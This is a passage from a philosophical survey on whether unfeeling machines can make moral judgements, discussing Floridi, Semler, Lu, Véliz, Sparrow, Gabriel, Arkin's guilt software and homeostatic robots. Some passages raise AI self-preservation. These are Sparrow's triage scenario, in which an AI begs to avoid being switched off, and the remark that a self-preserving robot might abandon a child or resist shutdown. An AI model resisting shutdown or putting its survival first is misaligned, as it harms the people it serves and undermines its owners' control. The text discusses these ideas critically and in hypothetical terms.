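Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. The owner of a household robot might consider only the orders it receives and what it does, while its programmer would also consider the code. If the robot learns its owner's habits, it seems to the owner to change its own rules, but the programmer may see a fixed learning procedure storing new data.

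Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the chosen features. For a robot that gives out painkillers, the threshold might be a maximum daily dose. The robot is morally good at that level if all its actions stay within the limit, and evil if any action exceeds it. They use "evil" without implying that the robot meant harm or deserves punishment.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues that an artificial agent that cannot modify the table of rules controlling it is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. The designer can see a difference between such an agent and a human being that the user cannot. This objection seems to apply to Welsh's robot, whose duties and tiers stay as he wrote them.

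Floridi and Sanders could accept much of this. From the designer's point of view, a robot that cannot change its rules is not adaptable, so it fails their test for moral agency at that level. They also separate being a moral agent from being responsible, so they can still hold the designer responsible. But then the same robot can be a moral agent from its owner's point of view and not from its designer's. That may be acceptable as a way of describing systems, but it will not satisfy anyone who wants to know whether the robot really makes moral judgements.

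Critics can also object that the definition is too broad. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals and organisations can be moral agents, and they call including artificial agents the main "cost" of their approach. Fabio Fossa, who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the definition makes sense for engineers, who already use "agent" so broadly that it applies to thermostats, but that philosophers should describe these machines as tools that carry out tasks within moral limits set by people.

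The definition also does not require understanding. According to *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, a being is accountable only if it adequately understands basic moral principles and concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". That is why people do not punish someone whose psychosis prevents them from understanding what they did. A system could be interactive, autonomous, adaptable and very dangerous without any such understanding.

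The functional argument lets people assess whether a machine's act is right without first settling what goes on inside the machine. But people who don't already accept the definition need not conclude that the machine judges, and the argument's proponents deliberately leave blame aside. They might accept these limits, since *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later treatment of the idea, presents it as a complement to the traditional approach of asking whether artificial agents have feelings and other mental states.

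### Understanding and reasoning without experience

Semler (2024) accepts that moral agency requires understanding but argues that a machine could have it. She claims that the core capacities of moral agency can exist without phenomenal consciousness. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar summarise the argument, AI systems may be able to act, possess moral concepts, understand morality and respond to moral reasons. If these capacities are enough for moral agency and none requires feeling, an unfeeling machine could be a moral agent.

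In the case of the toddler in the stream, a robot that responds to reasons would go in because the child is likely to drown, but would stay on the bank if the child were swimming safely with a parent. If it understands why drowning matters, it should also recognise the danger in a case that looks different, such as a child locked in a hot car. These are all things the robot can do, and none is described in terms of what it feels.

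The natural objection is that someone who has never suffered cannot know what is bad about suffering. At best, such a being would understand "cruel" as a person blind from birth understands "red". A defender of the view could reply that people born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that hurting others is wrong, and act on this. But these people have other feelings, including fear and grief, so they are poor evidence about a being that has none. Sentimentalists, who think moral judgement depends on emotion, would deny that moral understanding is possible without feeling.

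Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets out what a machine would have to do before it made sense to say that it had an ethics of its own, and not just the ethics of its designers. There are three conditions:

- *Moral reasoning*: the system works out which principles it should follow, as well as what those principles imply.
- *Moral intentionality*: it plans to do what is right on the basis of principles it has derived.
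- *Moral reflection*: it examines its principles and revises them when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu defines all three by what the system does. Forming rules, checking them for consistency and generalising from them count as real reasoning, even if the system experiences nothing. An intention is a state that organises later action, and it doesn't require a strong desire. People often intend to keep a promise they don't feel like keeping.

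Welsh's truck case shows how demanding this is. Simple addition led the robot to put the letters before the child. A system with moral reflection would detect the conflict with its other principles and change how it compares values. In Welsh's design, people noticed the problem, and Welsh introduced the tiers. So even if his robot passes all of Welsh's tests, it does not meet Lu's conditions.

Lu makes a similar point about board games. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive search and to human methods of evaluating positions. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and its successors found new strategies that professional players then studied. Lu thinks it is reasonable to credit AlphaGo with insight into Go, and says it could become reasonable to credit a machine with insight into ethics too. By this standard,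 Welsh's robot is more like Deep Blue than AlphaGo.

One objection appeals to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically and functionally identical to people but have no experience. If a zombie could display all three capacities, displaying them may seem to be only an imitation of moral thought. Lu replies that the best explanation of sustained and original moral behaviour is that the system really has the capacities, and that scientists do not normally have to rule out every imaginable imitation. The example even supports Lu's view, because zombies function just as people do, so if they are conceivable, reasoning without experience is too. An opponent can still argue that a zombie would not be a complete moral subject, and Lu leaves that dispute open.

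Lu argues that current language models do not meet the conditions because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word and cannot derive their own principles. The first reason is weak, since Lu's conditions concern what a system can do, and how it produces its sentences cannot disqualify it. The second would be decisive if true, but it needs testing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also deny that current systems have a full sense of justice, but they report that the best models can pick out what matters morally in new cases, and are more consistent than most people when the wording changes.

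Semler's and Lu's arguments bear most directly on whether a machine can judge. They do not show that it would judge well, since a system could reason consistently from terrible principles. Lu also does not claim that a machine that met the conditions would be responsible for its acts, because responsibility might require consciousness or something else the conditions leave out.

### Fairness without fear or favour

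The last argument treats the absence of feeling as an advantage. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, imagine two residents of a care home who both want the television remote. The robot gives it to one and explains to the other that she watched her favourite programme the day before. A tired care worker might have given it to whichever of them complained less. Michael Anderson is a computer scientist and Susan Leigh Anderson a philosopher, and their argument has these premises:

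1. Acting rightly often requires impartiality.
2. Strong emotion, and a tendency to favour themselves and those close to them, often make people partial.
3. A machine could apply moral principles without these failings.
4. So a machine without feelings might act rightly more often than people do.

Critics object that a machine without emotions cannot appreciate the feelings of the people it affects. The Andersons answer that a machine could detect those feelings and include them in its calculations, which requires only cognitive empathy. They have programmed a robot this way to remind patients to take their medicine. Even if people with damage to emotional parts of the brain make bad decisions, a lack of emotion might not affect machines in the same way.

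MacIntosh extends the argument to law. The rule of law is supposed to make people live by principles that apply impartially for everyone's benefit, but the people who administer it are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted. A machine need not be, so he concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible. He gives the example of a country that is tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons that the country itself had programmed might spare more lives, because they would not be seeking revenge.

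MacIntosh acknowledges that fallible people would design these machines, but replies that they could work at leisure, have colleagues check the work and consult groups with different views. These safeguards deal well with anger and tiredness, but less well with prejudices that the programmers and their colleagues share, and a mistake in software can spread much further than one judge's mistake. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than a line of its code, so a robot that feels no anger can still very easily be made to act aggressively.

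MacIntosh also considers whether law consists of rules that a machine could apply. He distinguishes a "rote" conception, in which officials apply clear rules literally, from a "deliberation" conception, in which people argue about what ambiguous rules mean. He thinks machines could handle both, because law only has to be good enough. For the rote conception, he imagines a machine that gives lighter sentences to offenders who show more remorse, which a human interviewer rates from one to ten. For the deliberation conception, he imagines a machine that picks at random among the parties' interpretations until it finds one it can support from earlier cases.

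Neither example does much to ensure impartiality. An interviewer who likes some offenders better than others can pass that bias to the machine through the ratings. Random choice favours nobody, but it could give two people in identical situations opposite verdicts. The machine could avoid this by applying its first verdict to all later identical cases, though the first defendant would still have won or lost by chance.

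Feelings also sometimes lead people to disobey a bad rule. A guard may disobey a cruel order because he pities a prisoner, while an impartial machine might carry it out on everyone. MacIntosh accepts that a machine that always obeyed the law would not fully understand it, since part of understanding law is knowing when to break it. He also accepts that some roles call for feeling. A machine could do the physical work of caring for dying patients, but he considers this second best because the work should be done with compassion.

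Neely and Winfield doubt that machines would reason better about morality than people do. Neely thinks a machine might be better at keeping all the relevant factors in mind, but would otherwise be in the same position as everyone else. Their doubts do not refute the modest version of the argument, that a machine may act more fairly in a limited task with principles that people have already agreed on. Researchers can measure whether it does, for instance by giving it and human officials the same cases with only the names changed.

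A good result would show that the machine acts rightly in those cases, but not that it makes judgements, since a lottery is also impartial and makes none. The Andersons hold that machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

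## The view that without feeling there is no moral judgement

Several philosophers think a machine needs feeling to make a moral judgement, rather than merely select an outcome as a lottery does, but they disagree about why. Some hold that a moral judgement is itself a feeling, or the expression of one. Others hold that a judge needs feeling to understand suffering, to speak with authority or to act for the right reasons. A reply to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

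### Judgement as a feeling or attitude

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone cannot produce moral judgements. Someone who applied his argument to robots might put it like this:

1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Beliefs alone move nobody. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry.
3. So a moral judgement is more than a belief. It includes, expresses or depends on a sentiment, such as disapproval.
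4. A robot that feels nothing has no sentiments.
5. So it makes no moral judgements.

Many philosophers accept some version of the first step. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment*, for example, describes moral judgements as the place where thought becomes practical. The fourth step is weaker, because "sentiment" can mean either a feeling, like a pang of guilt, or anything that moves a person to act, felt or not. A robot without feelings lacks sentiment in the first sense. But the umbrella example only shows that action needs sentiment in the second sense, since people can want to stay dry without feeling anything in particular.

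Philosophers in Hume's tradition differ over which kind of emotion moral judgement requires. Hume described moral approval as a distinctive pleasure and disapproval as an uneasiness, which suggests that he had felt states in mind. But he also recognised "calm passions", which people know more by their effects than by how they feel.

A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), defended an early form of expressivism, the view that moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe facts. On his account, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, as if in a tone of horror. If the horror has to be real, a robot that calls a theft wrong without feeling anything says the words but makes no moral judgement. Ayer also thought that people use moral words to arouse feelings in others and get them to act, which a robot could do without feeling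 anything itself.

The later expressivist Simon Blackburn requires less. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he describes a gradual climb from simple preferences to full moral concern. Someone on the way up chooses consistently, resists changing their mind and encourages others to choose the same way. Near the top, they are also ready to feel anger and guilt. A machine might manage the practical part of this climb without the emotional part.

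In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz argues that to think stealing is wrong is to be disposed to have certain emotions, such as anger at thieves and guilt about one's own thefts. A person can therefore think stealing is wrong while perfectly calm. Prinz takes emotions to be perceptions of changes in the body, such as a racing heart, so on his theory a robot with no bodily emotions cannot think stealing is wrong. Because he allows that emotions can be unconscious, his theory excludes the robot mainly because it lacks the right kind of body.

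Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses the weaker meaning of "sentiment" to defend unfeeling agents. She points out that the popular Humean account now defines a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A teacher may want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, without the wanting feeling like anything to her. She may feel pleasure when she gets the marker, but Semler argues that this is an effect of satisfying the desire, not the desire itself. By this standard, a robot could want people to be well off.

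Welsh's robot has something like a state that moves it to act, since its program always directs it to carry out the duty it ranks highest. But a thermostat also has a state that makes it act, and nobody thinks a thermostat disapproves of the cold. An expressivist like Blackburn would want the robot to show its stance in many situations, including in how it responds to other people's conduct.

Sentimentalism can also be a theory of what makes acts wrong, rather than of what happens in the person judging them. Adam Smith thought people should check their judgements by imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about their conduct. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, considers whether a machine could help play this part. Such a machine could learn from many more societies than one person sees, which might correct for a narrow upbringing.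 But Tomczak thinks following rules would not be enough, because a spectator who does not understand emotions cannot truly sympathise.

Smith's impartial spectator judges by feeling, so a machine that does not feel could not be such a spectator. It might still predict what the spectator would feel. If "wrong" means "what an impartial spectator would disapprove of", then a machine that correctly predicts disapproval of an act has a correct moral belief about that act, even if the machine itself disapproves of nothing.

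Cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, reject the third step of Hume's argument. Some deny the first step, because a severely depressed man may judge that he ought to visit his sick mother and have no inclination to go. Others deny the second, holding that the belief that an act is wrong can motivate someone by itself. A cognitivist can still accept that people learn much of what they know about right and wrong through their feelings. Hume's argument therefore rules out an unfeeling judge only for those who think the sentiments must be felt or bodily, and the fact that moral judgements move people does not show that sentiments must be either.

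### Knowing what suffering is like

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, calls her view Humean, but much of her case is about knowledge. She imagines philosophical zombies that give to charity and betray their friends without ever feeling joy or guilt. They clearly do good and harm, but so do hurricanes. Véliz argues that they are not moral agents:

1. A moral agent responds to moral reasons, such as the fact that an act will hurt someone.
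2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
3. A being that feels nothing has no such experience.
4. So it cannot respond to moral reasons, and it is not a moral agent.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. For such a machine, she says, values are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. This is a fair description of Welsh's tiers and moral force. Véliz also rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents, because she thinks only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

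She requires only a general sense of pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of pain, because the general sense lets people imagine how their actions would affect others. They may flinch at the thought of injuring someone. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler discusses a related argument by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno about the word "wrong". Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp why some colours seem calming, because that depends on how they look.

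Semler replies that the woman still has the concept *red* and can learn which colours calm people and why. In the same way, an unfeeling agent could know that pain makes people suffer, that they want it to stop and that causing it is usually wrong. It would lack only knowledge of what pain is like. People often make moral judgements without this kind of knowledge. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, but many people understand that hurting one is wrong. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally.

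Véliz has a good answer to these examples, since everyone in them has felt some pain. Semler accepts that her own claim is partly speculative, because no known being understands morality without any consciousness. But she asks why a small amount of feeling should make so much difference. If a man does not learn what depression is like from his own sadness, it is unclear how he could learn about torture from a stubbed toe.

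Feeling may matter to moral judgement because a person who stubs a toe experiences something bad. He then knows that pain is worth avoiding, as well as that people avoid it. A robot that does not feel would know that people avoid pain, but about whether pain is worth avoiding it would know only what it has learned from its programmers or training data. This seems to be a real gap in its understanding, but it does not show that the robot cannot judge, because people often make sound judgements from what they have only been told. For example, a doctor who has never had a migraine can judge that it would be cruel to withhold a patient's medicine.

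Véliz also points out that algorithms cannot question their goals. Some for-profit colleges in the United States use them to find people in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements, and the algorithms do not consider whether it is wrong to prey on these people. If a chess program had moral objections to chess, it could at least switch itself off. This is a serious criticism of existing systems and of Welsh's robot, which cannot revise its duties. But the same criticism follows from Lu's requirement of moral reflection, which does not mention feeling, so the defect may be in how the machines reason.

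She also has a more practical concern, that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame. This is a reason to use the label carefully, but it is not evidence that a machine could never deserve it. Welsh and the Andersons also show that someone can credit a machine with moral decisions and still blame its makers for what it does.

### A life behind the words

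In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) focuses more on what gives a moral claim its weight. He imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to do no more, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

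Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish and shallow. Using an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage would not be shallow, because it does not matter who does a sum. But Sparrow follows the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita in holding that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. If Adam comes to regret his father's death, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and the fact that the app usually gives good advice will not help him.

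The story leads Sparrow to claim that the authority of a moral statement depends on who makes it. The same sentence may be profound from someone who has faced a similar choice and banal on a tea towel. People with moral authority "stand behind" their words. Their lives show that they understand what they are talking about, and others can hold them responsible for what they say. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow thinks it also lacks the kind of face and body that would let people tell sincerity from pretence. He concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and that it can give ethical advice only as a book can.

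But authority affects how far listeners should trust a claim, not whether the speaker has made a judgement. A ten-year-old can judge that a bully is cruel without having much moral authority. Good reasons can also persuade people whatever their source. If an unsigned note reminded Adam of something his father used to say about growing old, he should still think about it. Sparrow partly agrees, since he says anyone can usefully explain a theoretical idea such as expected utility. Adam's main fault is that he does not think, and he would be just as shallow if he obeyed a wise uncle without question. His story is a good argument against handing moral decisions to machines, but it leaves open whether the app has judged anything.

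Sparrow's point about remorse is harder to answer. He argues that a machine's decisions would not be decisions *for* the machine, because its life could not be blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness. If Welsh's robot left the toddler in the stream, it might record the death and go on to the post office. A defender could reply that people feel remorse because they already see that what they did was wrong, so the judgement comes first. Sparrow could answer that someone incapable of remorse has never fully understood what "wrong" means, which returns the dispute to whether understanding requires experience. Sparrow has at least identified a way in which people can answer for their acts and Welsh's robot cannot, and Welsh would not deny this.

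### The Turing Triage Test

People feel remorse towards someone, usually the person they have wronged. In an earlier paper, *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Sparrow used this to ask when a machine would matter morally as much as a human. He modelled his test on Alan Turing's, which a machine passes if people cannot tell from its conversation that it is a machine.

Sparrow imagines a hospital that has lost most of its electricity. There is enough power to keep only one of two patients on life support, and the senior medical officer has to make a choice that may haunt her for years. Later, the hospital's diagnostic AI, which can pass the Turing test, starts to use power that the surviving patient needs. Switching the AI off would destroy it permanently, and it begs her to let it go on existing. The AI passes Sparrow's triage test if this second choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first,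 so that it would sometimes be reasonable to save the AI and let the patient die.

Many philosophers think that being a person means having certain abilities, such as self-awareness and long-term planning. Sparrow argues that if they are right, future machines will count as persons and will eventually have greater abilities than human beings. The officer would then always have to save the machine. Sparrow finds this conclusion so hard to accept that he rejects the theory. He prefers an account, also from Gaita, on which a person is a being towards whom remorse, grief and sympathy make sense. He thinks nobody could seriously be haunted for years by the death of a machine.

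Sparrow supports this with the example of a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in flashing lights. Its engineer explains which patterns mean pain and which mean happiness, and everyone tries to treat it kindly. Then she comes back and says she was reading the wrong manual. He thinks that after this, nobody can ever be sure what the machine feels, or whether it feels anything. People do not normally have such doubts about each other, because they see pain in a face without inferring it. Giving the machine a lifelike face would not help, since people who knew that someone had designed it could still wonder what, if anything, the machine felt.

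The engineer's mistake shows how easily people could be wrong about a machine's feelings, but not that it has none. The emphasis on faces is also doubtful. Some people are born with paralysed facial muscles, and it is just as right to grieve when they die. Sparrow could reply that these people are still flesh and blood, which he does say matters. But then the face doesn't make the difference, and he needs another reason to think that only flesh and blood can feel.

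The test is about whether a machine is a moral patient, meaning something that can be wronged. Welsh would expect his robot to fail it. Failing would count against the robot as a moral judge only if every moral agent must also be a moral patient.

### Acting for the right reason

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a machine to follow. The second would apply even if the weapons chose as well as people do. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) rejects this second argument, summarising it as the claim that such weapons should not decide matters of life and death because they cannot act for the right reasons.

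The argument draws on just war theory, which traditionally requires soldiers to fight with the right intentions. Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. The war is just, and he obeys every rule about whom he may kill. Most people would still think there was something wrong with sending him to fight. A machine does not hate anyone, so they also imagine a soldier who follows the rules but is completely unmoved by moral considerations. They think a machine would be like him, because it lacks the attitudes that acting for a reason requires.

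Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers do not always live up to the ideal. A weapon that cannot act for bad reasons may be morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour may directly express the reasons of its human commanders. If so, the act may have a right reason behind it even though the weapon does not have that reason itself.

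The results matter too. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) compares a soldier and a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and makes factual mistakes. The machine has no moral reasons but is wrong only 5% of the time. It would be strange to accept four times as many wrongful attacks just so that a being with good motives made each decision. Purves and his co-authors accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh their objection, so they are not defending an absolute ban.

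Whether the argument shows that machines cannot judge depends on what acting for a reason involves. Parthemore and Whitby (2012) also hold that a moral agent must do the right thing for appropriate reasons, and they add demanding mental requirements, including self-awareness. Semler thinks much less is enough. An agent acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of that belief and desire.

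Suppose one robot enters the stream to cool its motors and happens to push the toddler to the bank, while Welsh's robot enters because it has worked out that the toddler will otherwise drown. The danger to the child makes the rescue right, and it also explains why Welsh's robot acts, but not why the other robot does. Purves and his co-authors could insist that Welsh's robot only processes a symbol for the danger and has no belief about it. That objection is about whether the robot's symbols mean anything, and it would need a separate argument. If the symbols have meaning, the claim that no unfeeling machine can act for the right reason is hard to defend.

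### Animals among animals

In *Could a Robot be Conscious?*, Gabriel answers "No" and connects consciousness and morality to animal life. The first part of his argument is that consciousness has biological preconditions. Every known conscious being is a living organism whose nervous system developed as part of a whole body with a long evolutionary history. Gabriel compares the word "consciousness" to "water". Aristotle was talking about H₂O when he talked about water, although he did not know its molecular structure. In the same way, Gabriel thinks, people who talk about consciousness are talking about something biological, even though nobody yet knows exactly what it requires. He concludes that a robot made entirely of inanimate matter could not be conscious.

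The second part concerns people's ideas of what a human being is, which affect how they act. One person may think she has an immortal soul that God is testing, and another that she is a clever ape whose purpose is to spread her genes. Gabriel argues that morality depends on the ability to live by such an idea, and specifically on people's capacity to think of themselves as animals living among other animals. On this view, robots matter morally only as property. Someone who smashes Gabriel's garden robot wrongs Gabriel but not the robot, which can no more be wronged than a beach can.

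The comparison with water supports Gabriel's view less than it seems to. Before chemists knew what water was, nobody could have said for certain which other substances contained it. Similarly, Gabriel says scientists do not yet know the minimum that consciousness requires in the brain. The known cases of consciousness make a biological requirement plausible, but they all come from a single history of life on Earth. Gabriel calls conscious robots an "extremely weak" possibility, meaning that nothing known supports it but it involves no contradiction.

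Welsh could accept all of the first part, since his robot is not supposed to be conscious. The second part is a more serious objection to his position. Gabriel says that an animal's intelligence begins with the problem of staying alive, whereas people give a machine its problems. On this view, a robot that ranks "basic physical needs" has no needs of its own and is working on someone else's problem.

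Parthemore and Whitby agree that a moral agent must be alive, but they define a living thing by its organisation, as a system that continually produces and maintains itself. A machine that did this could count as alive, whatever its parts were made of. Welsh's robot does not, because people build and repair it.

A defender could also ask why a judge has to share the kind of life it judges. Morality may well have come from the needs of vulnerable social animals, but something that is not such an animal might still be able to work out what those needs require, just as someone who doesn't play football can referee a match. Gabriel's argument is a more convincing reason to deny that the robot is a member of the moral community, with claims of its own, than to deny that it can judge.

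### Morality judged by its output

Anthony Beavers worries about what machine ethics might do to people's idea of morality. In *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism* (Beavers, 2011), he starts with how people came to apply the word "thinking" to computation, and he expects the same to happen to "morality". Engineers need something they can build, and they have found the traditional moral theories hard to implement, so they tend to assess a machine by what it does. One proposal is a Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if its moral behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's.

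If passing such a test is enough to be moral, an inner life with a conscience and intentions might still be one way of being moral, but not a necessary one. Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents would then disappear, for the opposite reason to Véliz's. She thinks explicit agents would need everything that full agents have, whereas under the test both would count as moral despite their differences. Responsibility would mean only having caused something. Beavers calls this a form of ethical nihilism, because it removes the inner sanctions and accountability that traditional ethics relies on.

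People care about more than behaviour. A boy who apologises because his mother made him has said the right words, but his sister may reasonably want him to be sorry. People would lose something if they all came to treat a machine's perfectly worded apology as equal to a sincere one.

Defenders of machine judgement need not accept the test that Beavers fears, however. Semler and Lu ask whether a machine understands moral concepts and responds to reasons, and matching answers alone would not settle that. How a machine reaches its answers can also matter, even if it has no inner life. Welsh's robot, for example, derives its duties in steps that engineers can read, rather than looking up answers in a stored list.

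This does not replace the inner sanction Beavers describes. A person tempted to do wrong may hold back because of how they would feel afterwards, even if nobody would find out. A robot without feelings has no conscience of this kind, so people have to check its rules and correct it when it goes wrong.

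## The view that robots need working equivalents of emotion and empathy

Some roboticists, philosophers and neuroscientists think a robot needs a substitute for the conscience it lacks, and they want to give it functional emotions. Fear, for example, makes a person drop what they are doing, look for the threat and avoid the place later. An internal state with the same effects in a robot is functional fear, even if the robot feels nothing.

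People who hold this view can agree with Welsh that a moral robot need not feel, but they think his rules and values leave out much of what emotions do. His tiers rank the toddler above the letter once the robot has represented both, but they do not make the robot notice the toddler during its errand. *Genes, affect, and reason* (Moss, 2016) describes a common argument for adding affect, or emotion in a broad sense. A robot's surroundings change constantly, and it could draw conclusions from them forever. Affect would filter its experience according to its goals and interests, leaving only a few options to consider. Moss warns that adding human-like affect is not straightforward, because affect in living things is part of an evolved biological system.

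### Emotions as interruptions

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) treat emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. An agent in a complicated world has many motives that change often, and too little time and computing power to reconsider them all at every moment. It has to filter out most new information while still letting urgent matters through. But the mechanism that lets a new motive in can also disrupt what the agent was already doing.

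In later versions of the theory, motives differ in "insistence", the tendency to get past the filter that protects attention. This would explain why people partly lose control when they are emotional. Someone waiting for a biopsy result may try to read a novel and find that the worry keeps coming back.

In *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) argued that a well-designed agent will have emotions without anyone installing them, because the mechanisms it needs produce emotional states "incidentally". To feel those states, the agent would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself. Nausea would require a body or a simulation of one as well, but Sloman thought an almost bodiless intelligence could be disappointed when a mathematical discovery fell through. Prinz would disagree, because he takes emotions to be perceptions of bodily changes.

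The argument gives a good reason to build robots that can interrupt themselves. It is less clear that every such robot would have emotions, since a phone can stop playing music for a call without having any. The argument also concerns what a design requires and does not report on a working robot. Ten years later, *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) still described a setting in which someone might design an agent with some of these features. An insistent motive also need not be moral. For example, a robot could be so agitated about a late letter that it failed to notice the child.

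### Guilt as a running total

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam programmed a version of guilt for armed military robots and tested it in simulation. Arkin explains in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that they chose guilt because psychologists have found that it leads people to change their behaviour constructively.

After each attack, the robot compares the damage with the estimate it made before firing. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the program increases a variable called guilt. Criticism from operators also increases the variable, which cannot decrease during a mission. As its value rises, the program disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

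In one simulated mission, a robot helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs its first target expecting no harm to civilians, but the bomb kills two and badly damages a building. The designers' placeholder weights are 1 for each civilian death, 50 for each step by which the robot underestimated civilian casualties, and 25 for each step by which it underestimated damage to buildings. A factor of 0.75 reflects the mission's medium importance:

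0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This is over the limit for bombs, so the program disables them. The robot attacks its second target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the robot cannot fire again until people review the mission or an operator overrides the program.

Arkin's guilt variable works much like penalty points on a driving licence, and he does not claim that the robot feels guilty. The variable also depends more on surprise than on harm. If an attack killed twenty civilians, as the robot had predicted, the comparison would add no guilt, though some people feel terrible about a death they foresaw and thought justified. The scaling factor is also odd, because the same unexpected deaths produce half as much guilt on a very important mission as on an unimportant one.

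IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* raises the objection that guilt software can only work after a robot has done harm. Arkin's design partly addresses this with a separate component that checks each attack against a list of prohibitions before the robot fires. The guilt software is a backup for when that check fails, but it can't protect the first victims.

*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* raises a deeper objection. It uses Arkin's robot as an example of limited autonomy and argues that full autonomy needs a motivational component. A guilty person wants to stop feeling guilty and to make amends. The guilt variable restricts Arkin's robot by taking away its bombs, but the loss does not matter to the robot, and it does not plan its attacks to avoid guilt.

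### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose that a machine should have an overarching goal of its own, which is to preserve itself. Damasio is known for studying patients whose brain injuries affected both their emotions and their decisions. He and Man point out that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but do not say whose goals they are.

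Man and Damasio take as their model homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature within the range it needs to live. A homeostatic robot would monitor its own condition, such as its charge and the state of its materials, and act to keep each within safe bounds. Anything that pushed it towards a limit would count as bad for it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports their view that such a robot would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour, and that existing robots have none.

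Simple versions of the behaviour already exist. *Artificial Emotion*, a survey by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), describes iCub robots with battery sensors that become cautious and move less as their power runs down. The survey calls this "anxiety-like", though nobody labelled the state as anxiety for the robots. They slow down because an empty battery would stop them from finishing their task.

Homeostasis partly answers Gabriel's objection that people give a machine its problems. A homeostatic robot would at least have the problem of keeping itself going, though people would have given it that problem too. But trying to keep itself going would not make the robot moral. If it mainly prioritized its own survival, it might leave the toddler in the stream to save its battery, or resist when its owner tried to switch it off.

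Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, therefore combine vulnerability with empathy. They argue that existing work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising emotions and responding in the right tone, and that cognitive empathy without affect promotes sociopathic behaviour. They propose AI that is "artificially vulnerable" and fully empathic. According to USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain but fear for themselves, whereas AI is restrained by neither concern nor fear.

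The comparison between unfeeling robots and sociopaths is useful but incomplete. Sociopaths are dangerous partly because they want things for themselves and will use other people to get them. A machine with no interests of its own lacks that motive as well as empathy. Making the machine vulnerable would give it self-interest, and if its empathy then failed, it would be more like a sociopath than before.

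### Empathy through the robot's own states

One proposal for giving robots empathy is to copy parts of the nervous system. The roboticist Minoru Asada, whose work *Artificial consciousness* summarises, gave a robot a model of the nerves involved in pain and a simulation of mirror neurons, which are brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. He wanted the robot to catch others' distress and develop empathy from there.

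Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, build the same idea into the robot's symbols. In their design, a symbol is more than a label. It links a sign, such as a word or a cry, to the robot's memories of its own sensor readings and movements. The robot uses the same symbol when it goes through something and when it sees someone else go through it. They call this the mirror symbol hypothesis. The steps are roughly these:

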